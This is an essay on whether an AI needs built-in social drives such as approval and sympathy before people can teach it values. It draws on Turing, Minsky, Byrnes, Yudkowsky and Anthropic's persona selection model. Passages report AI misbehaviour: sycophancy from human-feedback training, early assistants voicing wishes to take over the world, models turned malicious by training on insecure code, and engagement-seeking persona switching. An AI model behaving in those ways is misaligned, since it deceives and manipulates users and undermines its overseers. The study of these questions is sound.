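# The Motivational Drives an AI May Need Before People Can Teach It

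## What a base drive is and what teaching can change

In 1950, the mathematician Alan Turing proposed raising a machine as people raise a child. The cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum, in MIT's *What children can teach us about building better AI*, calls this the oldest dream in artificial intelligence (AI). Turing wanted to produce intelligence, and people who take up his idea now often want to produce good values as well. They propose to tell an AI what is right, set it an example, correct it when it goes wrong, and expect it to turn out roughly as a well-raised child does. But most children, among other dispositions they bring to their lessons, want their parents' approval and find it unpleasant when somebody near them cries. A machine has neither disposition unless its designers or its training put it there, and it is an open question how much teaching can do for a learner that lacks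 both.

### Turing's child machine

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) reasoned that an adult mind has three sources: its initial state, its education, and its other experience. He estimated that programming an adult mind directly would take sixty programmers fifty years, so he suggested programming a child's mind and then educating it. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with little written in it and many blank pages, and hoped that what was already written would be easy to program. He did not expect the first attempt to succeed. An experimenter would build a child machine, see how well it learned, then change the design and try again. This process would do the work that natural selection did for humans, but faster.

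Turing's teaching method began with reward and punishment. Whatever happened shortly before a punishment signal must become less likely to happen again, and whatever happened shortly before a reward signal more likely. Turing remarked that these definitions "do not presuppose any feelings on the part of the machine". A punishment in this sense is only an input with a certain effect on later behaviour.

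Turing saw that rewards and punishments could be only part of teaching. If the teacher has no other way of reaching the pupil, the information the pupil receives is limited by the number of rewards and punishments, each of which works like one answer in a game of Twenty Questions. Identifying one letter of the alphabet takes four or five yes-or-no answers, so a pupil would need thousands to discover a poem this way. Turing joked that a child would end up very sore if every "no" were a blow. He therefore said the teacher also needed other, "unemotional" channels for giving orders in a symbolic language.

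An order has no effect unless something makes the machine obey it. Turing suggested two ways to do this. In a simple machine, rewards and punishments train the pupil to obey, and from then on the teacher can teach mostly through orders. In a more elaborate one, the designer builds in a system of logical inference and wires the machine to carry out any imperative as soon as it counts as well established. When the teacher says "Do your homework now", the machine stores the fact that the teacher said so, combines it with another stored fact, that everything the teacher says is true, and starts the homework. The step from accepted order to action is built into the machine, so it doesn't have to be taught.

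So the notebook is not quite blank, because Turing needed at least a built-in rule about what rewards and punishments do. He did not need the pupil to like the teacher, or to care about the teacher's opinion for its own sake. *Child machines* (Proudfoot, 2017), a history of the idea, quotes a passage in which Turing imagines a trained machine finding the schoolmaster's anger so ominous that the schoolmaster can put the cane away. The anger matters to such a pupil because the cane used to follow it. Proudfoot also describes Turing's own trials with a machine whose program was incomplete. A "pain" input cancelled tentative lines of the program, and a "pleasure" input made them permanent. Turing found the result disappointing, and the machine learned so slowly that it needed a great deal of teaching.

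### Drives, rewards and desires

A base drive is a source of motivation that a system has before teaching begins, like hunger in animals. A social drive is a base drive that concerns other people, such as wanting their approval or feeling bad when they suffer.

In a learning machine, a base drive would most naturally go in the reward function, which scores what happens as good or bad and so steers what the machine learns to do. Turing's two signals are an early version, operated by a person. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works from neuroscience, describes the human brain in a similar way in *Social drives 1* (2025). He holds that the brain runs a reinforcement learning algorithm, which learns by trial and reward, and that dozens of innate drives in the hypothalamus and brainstem supply the reward, scoring pain as bad and eating when hungry as good. On this model, as Asterisk's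 *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* summarises it, the learning part of the brain can learn almost anything, and a mostly hardwired steering part determines what it has to learn. The specific circuits Byrnes proposes are hypotheses, but his vocabulary is useful even if they turn out to be wrong.

According to Byrnes, what people ordinarily call wants, such as wanting world peace or a nap, are mostly desires. By this he means learned concepts that were active just before a reward and have come to seem good as ends in themselves. He argues that a desire lasts only while it matches some real and persistent pattern in the reward function, and that the brain soon unlearns one that keeps failing to predict reward. If he is right, a teacher can shape a pupil's desires, but they will last only if something in the pupil keeps rewarding them. For example, if a schoolmaster gave up the cane for good,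 a machine that never stopped learning would presumably stop minding his anger.

Two of the social drives in his account come up often in this subject. Sympathy Reward is his name for the reward people get from thinking that someone they regard as a friend feels good, or the penalty from thinking that the friend feels bad. Approval Reward is the same mechanism when the other person's feeling is about them. People have long taught through this second drive, if *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* is right that approval and disapproval have passed on norms by acting as reinforcement and punishment since early in human history.

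A drive is different from the concept of it. In *Two paths forward*, part of a series on brain-like AI, Byrnes describes an "altruism-related" innate drive as circuitry that helps explain why people sometimes find altruistic acts motivating, which is nothing like a dictionary definition of altruism. A machine could therefore have an excellent concept of altruism without having the drive. The grounding problem is that a designer who wants to install the drive at the start has to tie it to concepts, such as "friend" or "distress", that the machine hasn't learned yet.

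Base drives need not be social. *Intelligent Machines That Learn Like Children* (Scientific American, 2018) describes how the roboticist Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and his colleagues rewarded a Sony robot dog whenever its prediction errors shrank. The robot looked for things it could get better at predicting, and along the way it learned to grasp objects and exchange sounds with another robot, though nobody had programmed it to do either.

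A teacher can use two methods, instruction and modelling. Instruction is teaching by telling, and includes orders, explanations, praise and correction. In modelling, the learner copies what a person does. Donald Michie, a wartime colleague of Turing's who went on to build early learning machines, wanted a machine that could learn "by example and by precept". According to Proudfoot, he also thought that teacher and machine needed a rapport, and that without it there would be no dependable channel between them and the education would probably fail.

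### Attending, acquiring and adopting

When people say that a machine could "learn from people", they may mean that it could attend to them, acquire their knowledge and skills, or adopt their aims. Adopting an aim means coming to pursue it for its own sake, as opposed to knowing that someone else pursues it. A chess player preparing for a match does the first two without the third. She attends to her opponent by spending hours on his old games, and she acquires some of his knowledge and skill by learning to play his favourite opening as well as he does, but she never comes to want him to win.

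In *Bootstrapping Developmental AIs*, Stefik and Price (2024) sort an AI's competences by origin. Some are innate, some come from the system's own experience, and some are socially developed, meaning that other people have them and pass them on through teaching, imitation or writing. They add that an AI could not function at all without innate competences. But they define a competence as the ability to do something well, and one can be able to comfort a crying child without wanting to.

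Outward behaviour is also not enough to show what drives a robot. Scientific American describes iCub, a child-sized robot that had learned to push a toy truck. When it saw an experimenter fail to push the truck into place, it often finished the job. The researchers had given it no social drive, only a drive to reduce its prediction errors, and it moved the truck because doing so made the truck's position more certain. An onlooker would have called this helping, but the robot had not adopted the experimenter's aim. We would expect it not to help when the experimenter's failure made the truck's position more predictable.

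Most disputes about teaching values to machines are about whether a machine will adopt the values it is taught. Hardly anyone now doubts that a machine can learn a great deal from people, since language models already have.

### How a language model comes by its dispositions

*Passed the Turing Test* (2024) contrasts today's language models, which can pass for people in conversation, with the machines Turing imagined, which their makers would have raised like human children. A language model is a large neural network, a mathematical function with billions or more adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each word or fragment that might come next. Its developers set the weights in stages rather than raising the model like a child.

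Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The developers gather a vast body of mostly human writing, much of it from the web, hide part of it and, as Stefik and Price describe, have the network reconstruct what is missing. Usually the hidden part is the next word. If the network gave the true next word a probability of p, its penalty is −log p, which (with natural logarithms) is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. An automatic procedure then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the penalty smaller, and repeats this an immense number of times. To predict human writing well, the network has to learn grammar, facts, styles of argument and a good deal about what people want and how they feel. The result is a system that continues text. Given the opening of a kind or cruel letter, it will write more in the same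 tone.

Instruction tuning trains the network to answer requests. People write or select examples in which a request is followed by a good answer, and the developers train the network further on those answers, with the same kind of penalty as before. Before this stage, a model given a question may well continue with four more questions, as if completing an exam paper, whereas afterwards it tends to answer. Despite its name, the technique is closer to modelling than to instruction as defined above, because the network learns by reproducing examples of what a good assistant would write.

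Reinforcement learning from human feedback adds something like praise and blame. The model produces two answers to the same request, and a person marks the better one. Developers use many such comparisons to train a second network, the reward model, to score each answer. They assume that the probability of a person preferring answer a to answer b is 1/(1 + e^−(r_a − r_b)), where r_a and r_b are the two scores. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. The reward model is a full reward function, and it rewards human approval. This can lead to sycophancy, which is saying what pleases people instead of what is true or useful to them. Turing's arithmetic applies here too, since each comparison carries at most one bit of information. The method works as well as it does because pretraining has already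 supplied nearly everything else through an unemotional channel.

A base drive can be part of a reward function, as in Oudeyer's robot, part of a training objective such as predicting text, or a disposition that earlier training left in the weights. In the second case, it's debatable whether the finished model is in any sense motivated to predict or only has the habits that training on prediction produced. In the third case, "base" is relative to the stage of training. For people doing instruction tuning, whatever pretraining left in the model was there before their teaching began. If some of it resembles concern for others, then for their purposes the model has a social drive that nobody specified.

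Byrnes's argument that unsupported desires fade is about brains, which keep learning from reward throughout life. It does not carry over directly to a language model in ordinary use, which has finished its training. The reward model no longer scores its outputs, and a user who urges it to be kind does not change its weights. The argument would apply to a system that kept learning after its release.

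### Three learners and a toy

A numerical example illustrates the difference a base drive makes. Three learners can each take a toy that belongs to someone else. Taking it is worth 1 to each learner, and leaving it is worth 0. A teacher has told all three not to take it, and they can all repeat the rule, explain it and apply it to a new case equally well.

Learner A has no social drive, so it treats the rule as one more fact about the teacher, like the colour of her coat. Taking the toy gains it 1, so it takes the toy.

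Learner B loses 2 if a teacher sees it take the toy. If the probability of that is p, taking the toy is worth 1 − 2p on average, which is above 0 when p is below one half. With a one-in-ten chance of a witness B expects to gain 0.8 and takes the toy. With a nine-in-ten chance it expects to lose 0.8 and leaves the toy alone. (A human child who wants approval is probably less calculating than this. Byrnes notes that people can get a reward or a penalty merely by thinking, so that picturing the teacher's face may hurt even in an empty room.)

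Learner C loses 1.5 from the other's distress, whether or not anyone is watching. Taking the toy is worth 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so C never takes it.

More teaching would affect the three pupils differently. Repeating the rule to A, or telling it how much the owner loves the toy, achieves nothing. A teacher could threaten to confiscate something A values, though, and A would then start working out its chances much as B does. With B, the teacher can watch more closely or encourage B to believe that she is. Explanation helps C most. The calculation above assumes C knows that the owner will be upset. If C put the chance of that at q, the toy would be worth 1 − 1.5q to it, and it would take the toy whenever q was below two thirds. Telling C how much the owner loves the toy raises q and may change what C does.

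The teacher sees only what the learners do in front of her. While she is in the room, p is close to 1 and both B and C leave the toy alone, so she can't tell from their behavior which one she is teaching.

### Three positions

Much of the disagreement about how to teach an AI good values is about which of these learners the AI would be, and whether teaching could turn one into another. One position is that a social drive must come first, because a learner that cares nothing for people has no reason to adopt what they teach. A precursor of this idea is Marvin Minsky's theory that children take their goals from the people they are attached to. A second position is that general learning from people is enough, and that a system that learns thoroughly from what people say and do will also pick up their aims. The third is that the motive to learn should follow from a goal of serving wishes the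 system does not yet know. Its proponents formalize this as an assistance game, in which a person's preferences determine the machine's score and the machine has to learn those preferences from the person.

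## The case that a social drive must come first

People who propose to raise an AI like a child are relying on something in children that makes upbringing work. Those who think a social drive must come first have tried to identify it. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that a machine won't have it by default. Marvin Minsky had already sketched a mechanism for it, and Steven Byrnes has since drawn up a plan for building one.

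### Levers and machinery

Yudkowsky, who has long written about the risks of advanced AI, had often heard that a kindly AI needed nice parents and a gentle, occasionally strict upbringing. In *Detached Lever Fallacy* (2008) he compares this to a scene in an old science fiction show, which he knew only by hearsay. The heroes capture an alien ship that can pass straight through asteroids. Their captain finds a lever on its bridge, pries it up and takes it back to his own ship, in the belief that the lever does the work. (In the show, it does.)

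Kind words affect a child because they set off machinery that natural selection took millions of years to build, and an AI of unspecified design doesn't have it. Yudkowsky thinks people overlook this machinery because it never varies. Parents sometimes praise and sometimes scold, so they can see what difference it makes, but the child's capacity to respond is always there. He is fairly confident that if carbon can support this capacity, silicon can too, but someone would have to build the machinery as well as say the kind words.

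He supports this with a comparison from biology. Some animals grow a thick coat only when the weather turns cold. This takes more genetic complexity than growing the coat in all weather, because the animal needs a sensor for cold and a connection between that sensor and fur growth, as well as everything that makes fur. The cold supplies none of these instructions, so a lizard in the same weather grows no fur. Someone who puts the furry animal outside and sees its coat thicken may still credit the cold.

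By the same reasoning, kindness that appears only in response to kind parents is harder to build than kindness that appears regardless. Yudkowsky argues that a designer who can't build unconditional kindness can't build the conditional form either, and that an AI that only wants to make paperclips will still want to make them even if people raise it lovingly.

Children who grow up among adults speaking a mixture of half-languages end up speaking a creole, a language with a full grammar that none of the adults had, so they do more than copy what they hear. Soviet educators tried to raise selfless workers with posters and childhood indoctrination, and failed. Yudkowsky's explanation is that human children don't respond to any known upbringing by becoming selfless in that way.

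The Soviet example supports less than he wants it to. Nobody ran it as an experiment, and a better-designed programme might have worked better. It also involved ordinary children, who presumably wanted approval and felt for their friends. At most, it shows that teachers can't instil just any value even in pupils who have social drives, and it provides no evidence about pupils who lack them.

The blogger Scott Alexander later asked Yudkowsky why an AI wouldn't learn from punishment the way children do. A child punished for stealing could learn "don't steal" or "don't get caught stealing", and most children seem to learn at least some of the former. Yudkowsky returned to the fur example. He said evolution gives children a list of parts from which they can assemble a morality, and the right treatment gets them to assemble something like their parents' version. Alexander suggested a simpler explanation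 that requires no special moral machinery. A five-year-old is bad at stealing and gets caught even when he expects not to, so his brain settles on "never steal" and later fails to revise it. Yudkowsky answered with the Soviet case, some evidence that people are unusually good at detecting cheats, and an appeal to experimental psychology as a whole. These are reasons to think that children have innate social equipment, but they don't show that this equipment turns punishment into an aversion to stealing.

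Language models make the argument harder to apply, since their developers train them on an enormous record of human behavior. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares address this in *Can't we just train it to act like a human?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They repeat that brains aren't blank slates, and add that human brains are predisposed to learn both cruelty and kindness. They argue that an AI with a different architecture and origin would respond differently to a kindergarten. In a footnote, they say that training a model to imitate human traits doesn't give it those traits, just as an AI that imitates a drunk person doesn't become drunk.

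The footnote's example of drunkenness shows that a model can imitate a trait without having it, but not whether models do this with kindness. Drunkenness is a convenient example because being drunk means having alcohol in the blood, which slurring can't produce. But someone who imitates a strong chess player well enough to keep winning has become a strong chess player. Kindness seems to lie somewhere between the two. A con man can imitate it for an afternoon, but if someone acted kindly for decades, even when nobody could find out, we would start to doubt that he was imitating.

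### Minsky's imprimers

Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, had a theory of what the child's machinery does. *Attachments and Goals* (Minsky, 2005), a draft chapter of *The Emotion Machine*, tells a story about a girl named Carol who is playing with mud. She wants to fill a cup. She tries a fork, which fails, and then a spoon, which works, and she learns to use a spoon next time. In a second version, a stranger scolds her. She is frightened, runs to find her mother, and learns to avoid the place. In a third, her mother scolds her for the mess. Carol feels ashamed and learns that playing with mud was a bad thing to want.

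In Minsky's terms, trial and error teaches means by connecting a new subgoal, such as using the spoon, to a goal Carol already has, such as filling the cup. This can go on forever without giving her a goal that doesn't serve an older one. He therefore thought that people must get their high-level goals in another way, and proposed that pride and shame play a part. Praise from someone the child is attached to raises the priority of the goal she is pursuing at that moment, and blame from that person lowers it. Minsky called such a person an "imprimer", after the imprinting of young birds, and this kind of learning "impriming".

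The earlier toy example shows how this differs from fearing disapproval. Learner B valued taking the toy at 1 throughout and left it alone only when a witness was likely. Suppose instead that each reproach from an imprimer lowers the value a child places on taking the toy by 0.3. After four reproaches the value is 1 − 4 × 0.3 = −0.2, and the child no longer takes the toy even in an empty room. Four reproaches from a stranger might make her wary of the stranger, but they would leave the value at 1.

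Minsky left strangers out because, if anyone's praise could raise a child's goals, anyone could get her to do whatever they liked by changing what she wanted, and children with no defence against this would be less likely to survive. His earlier draft, from 2002, diagrams this defence as an "AND-machine", which raises the current goal only when it receives two inputs at once, the imprimer's presence and the imprimer's praise. An imaginary student in the chapter objects that he isn't immune to compliments, even from people he doesn't respect. Minsky concedes this and says attachment would be only one of several ways people acquire their goals.

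The defence also depends on the child attaching herself to the right people. Minsky draws on the psychiatrist John Bowlby, who concluded that infants attach mainly to whoever responds to them quickly and intensely, and that feeding them matters less. That person is usually a parent but can be another child. Newly hatched geese attached themselves to the zoologist Konrad Lorenz. Badly mistreated children may stay attached to the person who mistreats them, and Minsky describes how cults first cut recruits off from family and friends and then supply a prophet to take their place. If an engineer copied this rule into a machine, whichever user replied fastest and at greatest length could presumably change the machine's goals.

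At first the imprimer has to be present. An older child builds a mental model of the imprimer, uses it to predict what the imprimer would think of a plan, and feels proud or ashamed accordingly. Minsky thinks this is what people call conscience. If another part of the child's mind then gains control of this mechanism, the child can praise and blame herself and so choose which goals to raise in importance. She may eventually replace the values she was brought up with. A parent may welcome this, but someone who wants a machine to keep the values it was taught would have to decide whether to leave this stage out.

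Minsky knew of no brain region that had been shown to do what his theory describes, and he ended the chapter by saying that his ideas about imprimers might or might not be right. The evidence he cites concerns attachment in general. For example, infant rhesus monkeys separated from their mothers for six days still showed effects two years later, and longer separations did more harm. This suggests that attachment matters to development, but it doesn't show that praise raises goals only when it comes from an attachment figure, as his theory requires. He also left open how a raised goal becomes active at the right moment, a gap that his imaginary student points out.

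His theory is about people, and he says little in these drafts about giving a machine imprimers. In the 2002 draft he suggests writing programs that embody such theories and improving them when they fail. He opens one section of the 2005 draft with a remark by the computer designer Danny Hillis, who wanted to build a machine that would be proud of its makers.

### What turns events into reward

Byrnes reached a similar view from neuroscience and reinforcement learning. One of his clearest statements of it came in an argument with Viteri. In *Nature < Nurture for AIs*, Viteri asks readers to imagine an AI whose training resembles a human childhood in every relevant way, perhaps with a loving mother, playmates and a wider society to fit into. Viteri claims that for a sufficiently capable AI, the training data and procedure will matter more than transistors, gradient descent (the automatic adjustment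 of weights) and the network's design.

In a reply to *Nature < Nurture for AIs*, Byrnes objects that an environment isn't training data until somebody specifies how situations become rewards or penalties. Without that specification, nothing determines whether a learner in a living room should care about the mother, the sofa or the cat. He gives the example of a robot running AlphaZero, a program that learns chess by playing against itself. The robot would wander around the house until it found a chess set, then play itself for ten years. Its experience would be nothing like a human childhood, even though it had the same house and loving family as a human child.

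Viteri wrote that his imagined AI "has to" learn to play well with its peers. Byrnes answered that human children don't have to. Some are autistic, psychopathic or just introverted, he argued, and outside a few Western enclaves no adult makes children play with one another. In his view, most do it because they want to, and they want to because their brains, like those of many other animals, contain a drive to play. Amir and Lew-Levy, who study child development, argue that children between about three and seventeen invent knowledge and pass it on in peer cultures, and that such cultures appear regularly across very different populations. An innate drive would explain this pattern, but it might also arise wherever busy adults leave children together, so it doesn't single out Byrnes's explanation.

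Part of this dispute is about classification. Viteri counts the training procedure as nurture, and in machine learning the reward function is normally part of the training procedure. Byrnes compares the reward function to a child's innate drives and so counts it as nature. They could agree that it matters enormously and still classify it differently. Byrnes adds that somebody has to choose the reward function, and that raising an AI in a loving family doesn't replace that choice.

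Parents don't choose a child's drives. In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* (2023), Byrnes compares two sources of reward for a child who enjoys thinking defiant thoughts: the enjoyment itself and praise from parents. By his illustrative figures, the enjoyment might come 3,000 times a day and the praise a few times a day. If "a few" means three, the enjoyment comes a thousand times as often. It also comes at the exact moment of the thought and is always rewarding. Parents can't see the thoughts, so they sometimes praise a child who has misbehaved without getting caught, and the child may not even enjoy the praise.

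The same post bears on Alexander's suggestion that a child might learn "never steal" early and then stick with it. Byrnes calls this kind of explanation "learn-then-get-stuck" and accepts it for regional accents and some childhood phobias, but he thinks it is wrong about most of what people want. He reads the research on heredity as showing that the effects of parenting style mostly fade by adulthood. Whole populations also change their minds as adults, as Americans did about gay marriage, and people can have quite different personalities with their families and with their friends. All this fits his view that desires fade unless something keeps rewarding them. On that view, an adult who still doesn't want to steal must have something in him that keeps making theft unattractive.

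That inference is more convincing for broad changes of outlook than for a specific prohibition. An early aversion to stealing could survive because someone who never steals doesn't find out how rewarding it would be. Byrnes answers that a long life involves many changes of job, city and company, and that people end up trying a lot of things at least a little.

### The learner and its built-in teacher

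These arguments rest on Byrnes's division of the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem, as Asterisk describes it, consists mainly of the neocortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum. It builds a model of the world, makes plans and predicts how well they will work. At birth it produces little of use, like a neural network before training. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, supplies the rewards and runs the reflexes an animal needs before it has learned anything.

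Evolution couldn't reward only survival or reproduction, because an animal would find out that it had failed at either too late to learn from it. The steering subsystem therefore rewards many smaller things, which vary by species. Squirrels attend to acorns, and beavers may get a reward for picking up sticks. People attend to faces and voices, with some help from the superior colliculus, a largely innate visual area that can detect faces before the rest of the brain has learned what a face is. These differences lead squirrels to learn to bury nuts and people to learn to deceive one another, even though the learning parts of their brains have much the same structure.

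A few findings fit this division. A 2023 study cited by Asterisk found that the steering regions of the mouse brain hold a disproportionate share of its distinct cell types, which makes sense if evolution put most of the brain's species-specific detail there. Other researchers have found circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and drive the animal to seek company. A young songbird memorizes its tutor's song, but it improves because its own brain scores each attempt. Certain dopamine neurons respond according to how closely the note it has just sung matches the tutor's song.

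The songbird illustrates well Byrnes's claim that a learner needs something to turn examples into reward. Together, the findings make it plausible that innate circuits steer social behavior, but they don't confirm his account of which circuits produce sympathy or a wish for approval in people.

In his series on brain-like AI, Byrnes describes two paths to a safe AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system with abilities as broad as a person's). On the "controlled AGI" path, designers choose what the system should be trying to do, such as inventing a better solar cell without catastrophic side effects, and try to give it that aim. On the "social-instinct AGI" path, they work out which innate drives underlie human social and moral intuitions, edit them, presumably to remove schadenfreude, rage and the lust for power, and install the edited drives in the machine. They then give the machine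 suitable experience and let its particular aims develop, instead of choosing them. They trust it because of the process that formed its aims, which is also why one trusts a decent person.

He is somewhat more hopeful about this path because people are evidence that something like it can work, whereas there is no existing example of a controlled AGI. But he doesn't think designers could rely on the example of human decency alone, because the machine would probably not grow up with a human body in a human community, and they would probably have reconstructed only some of the relevant circuits. They would need a theory of how drives and experience combine to produce moral intuitions, which nobody has yet. He is also unsure how cleanly designers could separate the good instincts from the bad ones.

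Byrnes thinks that raising such a machine in a loving family would probably work once it had the drives. He dismisses trying it without them, noting that people have lovingly raised wolves and chimpanzees from birth, often with gruesome results. Even with the drives, a family might be impractical. A machine that ran a thousand times faster than a brain could get twenty years of experience in about a week, and thousands of hours of conversation with people would slow it down enormously. He suggests that it might learn mostly by watching videos instead.

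### One premise, different conclusions

These writers all hold that teaching works only on a learner whose makeup disposes it to respond, but they disagree about what to do next.

Yudkowsky sees the premise as a reason not to raise an AI like a child, and he doesn't recommend building in a child's instincts. He calls the human machinery sloppy and noisy, and says it works, to the extent that it does, because it was tested for a long time under particular conditions. A faithful copy would include a child's habit of misbehaving to find the limits and an adolescent's resentment of low status. If an AI needs to know the limits, he would rather it asked. He and Soares add that human empathy came from an evolutionary accident that is unlikely to recur in AI training. They therefore share only part of the position this section describes, since they think something must come before teaching but that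 it needn't be a human social drive.

Byrnes wants to build the machinery of human social instincts and hopes to leave out the parts that worry Yudkowsky. His success depends on how modular those instincts are. He thinks the circuits behind schadenfreude and compassion for friends are separate, so designers could turn down the first and turn up the second, though he expects side effects. One could also try to build the mechanism in Minsky's theory, but it differs from compassion. Carol's shame makes her give up a goal because her mother disapproves of it, and it would do the same if the goal were to be kind.

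### Does the structure have to be social?

The core of the argument is sound, because no learner responds to everything, and whatever makes it respond to one thing and ignore another must exist before the lesson starts. Even a critic of dividing behavior into nature and nurture could accept this. *The Developmental Systems Approach and the Analysis of Behavior* (Moore, 2016) describes a school of developmental science that gives context a central role in producing behavior, and context can affect only an organism that is able to respond to it.

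Saying that the structure must be social is a further step. Turing's logical machine carried out its teacher's orders because its designer had wired it to act on accepted imperatives, and the teacher's opinion of it played no part. Minsky himself describes another non-social arrangement. In the 1950s Arthur Samuel, a computer designer at IBM, wrote a program that learned to play checkers. It improved when it played stronger opponents and got worse when it played weak ones, so Samuel eventually let it learn only from records of master-level games. Minsky thinks attachment determines whose influence counts for a child. Samuel made that choice for the program, so it needed no attachment to the masters.

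The AND-machine could work the same way. It has to recognise an authorised teacher and a signal of approval, and an engineer could use a password to identify the teacher and a button to signal approval, with no pride or shame involved. Developers of language models already do something similar when they let a paid rater's preferences change the weights, but not a stranger's compliments in an ordinary conversation.

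Someone who thinks a social drive is necessary can fairly reply that these systems learned skills or obedience, and that none of them adopted an aim. But to support this reply, they would have to show, without relying on the lever argument, that only a social drive can get a learner from knowing what people want to wanting it too. Minsky's claim that trial and error yields only subgoals is an attempt to show this, but it is a conjecture. Even if trial and error can't create a high-level goal, any other process that rewrites goals could, such as further training.

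The comparison with fur also has a limit, because it assumes a fixed response that the animal could have produced unconditionally, and much of what people learn isn't like that. Suppose a community has a thousand customs, each of which could go one of two ways. Building in the right choices would take a thousand bits of information, while a mechanism for copying one's neighbours might take 200 (an invented figure), however many customs there were. Copying is the more complicated design for one custom, as with the fur, but much the simpler one for a thousand. Whether unconditional kindness is easier to build than kindness learned from others therefore depends on how much information kindness contains. If it includes most of what people know about one another's wants and feelings, designers may find it easier to build a system that can learn it than to specify it themselves.

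Yudkowsky accepts that some information has to come from the environment, and says that the hard part is structuring the AI's response to that information so that the AI ends up as intended. This is a different problem from having to program kindness by hand, but it is still serious for a machine that learns by copying people. Such a machine might copy how kind people talk but miss what they care about.

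Developers also don't have to write the structure by hand. In 2008, Yudkowsky asked whether programmers were really going to craft an AI's emotional responses line by line, as evolution had crafted ours gene by gene. But evolution produced ours without a designer, by keeping what worked, and training a neural network also produces mechanisms that nobody designed. Yudkowsky and Soares now say that modern training will produce values unlike human ones, and cite the way ChatGPT has seemed to lead mentally unwell people further into psychosis. They may be right, but this is a prediction about what training will produce. Their example would also fit a model that had learned a strong drive for approval, which is a kind of social drive, though not the one its developers wanted.

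## The case that general learning from people is enough

A learner needs some structure before people can teach it, but perhaps nobody has to design that structure. People have written a lot about how pupils respond to teachers, and a machine might learn to respond the same way from that writing. Or it might pay attention to people for the same reason it pays attention to anything useful.

### Predicting how a pupil responds

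Byrnes had challenged Viteri to specify what turns life in a household into training data. In the discussion under *Nature < Nurture for AIs*, Viteri answered that the machine could train by predicting what it observes, as a language model trains by predicting text. Designers would then not have to decide that the mother matters more than the sofa. She would presumably come to matter more anyway, because she is much harder to predict.

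The argument is more convincing if the machine learns from human writing, which contains many lessons and what the pupils did next. As an invented example, suppose a network reads a thousand stories in which a child is holding another child's toy. In half of them, an adult explains that the owner is upset, and nine in ten children give the toy back. In the other half, nobody explains, and one in ten does. A network that ignores the explanation can do no better than assign each outcome a probability of one half, which gives an average penalty (log loss) of about 0.69. A network that uses the explanation can reduce this to about 0.33. Training therefore pushes the network to learn how a child's behavior depends on what adults say.

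This answers part of Yudkowsky's argument about fur, in which someone had to build the sensor for cold and connect it to the fur, because here the data already contains the connection. But a lizard that learned to predict the coats of ten thousand furry animals would know how fur depends on cold and still wouldn't grow any. A language model is better placed than the lizard because it both predicts and produces text.

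Byrnes thought a machine that learned only to predict its family would behave strangely. If a mother said "How are" and then pressed a button on the machine, it would say "you doing, my sweet child?", because it had learned her lines. It would say "I'm hungry" when other people tend to say so. If its designers gave it an internal hunger signal, it would learn to ignore the signal because it doesn't help predict what the family will do. He is right that a pure predictor learns every part in the household and has no reason to treat the child's part as its own.

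Viteri's remedy was to let the machine act as well as predict. He imagined a "kindergarten" of language models that exchange messages while each trains on its own texts. Each model would predict better with information from the others, and the others would stop talking to a liar, so he expected honest and efficient communicators to do best. Byrnes replied that he had known a couple of high-functioning sociopaths who communicated as much as anybody. Viteri saw nothing wrong with such people unless they damaged the communication around them, in which case he expected selection to remove them. But selection can only remove liars if the others notice the lies, so a model in the kindergarten has the same incentives as Learner B, who left the toy alone only when a witness was likely.

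Byrnes granted that a machine trained to imitate many human children might behave like a child, calling this "not a crazy hypothesis". Viteri said he wasn't proposing that. But developers of AI assistants do something close to it, except that they train on the writing of people of all ages.

### Characters learned from text

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how a model that has learned many characters could come to play one of them. Anthropic, the maker of the AI assistant Claude, published the paper, which credits its main idea to earlier writers. In the paper's example, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself. To continue this story well, a network needs some model of what each of them wants and believes. Pretraining on countless such texts teaches it to simulate a large range of characters,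 or personas. Later stages of training, called post-training, select one of these characters, the Assistant, and refine it.

One suggested rule for predicting what a training example will teach is to ask what sort of character would give this answer to this request. Training on the example makes the Assistant more like that character. Suppose the network gives a probability of 0.9 to the Assistant being a careful helper and 0.1 to its being malicious. Its developers train it on an example in which a user asks for ordinary code and the Assistant hides a security hole in it. If a careful helper would do this one time in a hundred and a malicious one half the time, Bayes' rule raises the probability of malice from 0.1 to about 0.85. If the user had asked for insecure code, perhaps for a class on security, both characters would be about equally likely to supply it, and the probability would stay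 at about 0.1.

Marks and colleagues compare this to raising children. A child praised for bullying learns to be a bully, whereas a child praised for playing a bully in the school play learns to act. They cite experiments on language models that fit the comparison, including some in which training a model on insecure code made it malicious in unrelated conversations unless the training prompts had asked for such code. A model can also learn how to behave from a description. One that had only read that an assistant named Pangolin answers in German answered in German when told to respond as Pangolin.

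If this account is right, a pretrained model can already respond to explanation and blame as people do before anyone starts teaching it. Some of the characters it can play want approval, and some are moved by other people's distress. So a social drive may still precede teaching, without anyone specifying it. The grounding problem would also be much less serious, because a model that learns from stories learns concepts such as "friend" and "distress" along with how characters respond to them.

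The range of characters also includes bad ones. Assistants early in post-training sometimes express a wish to take over the world and make paperclips. Marks and colleagues attribute this to stories about AI takeover, since nothing else in the training would plausibly encourage it. They recommend adding stories about admirable AIs as role models.

Post-training could also create motives that don't belong to any character. If developers trained an assistant to keep users engaged, for example, the network might learn to try one persona after another until the user stayed. The system would then have a drive for engagement even if none of its characters did. Marks and colleagues think training will usually adapt existing characters, much as evolution adapted one forelimb into wings and flippers, because that is easier than building new motives. They also expect that much longer post-training could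 weaken this tendency. Post-training grew substantially in 2025, and their impression is that their account didn't become a worse guide to how assistants behave, though they haven't measured this.

### Whether a performance is enough

The main objection is that the Assistant is only a character the model plays. In the *persona selection model*, a shorter statement of the same account, Anthropic describes the Assistant as "pure roleplay" before post-training and says the basic picture remains true afterwards.

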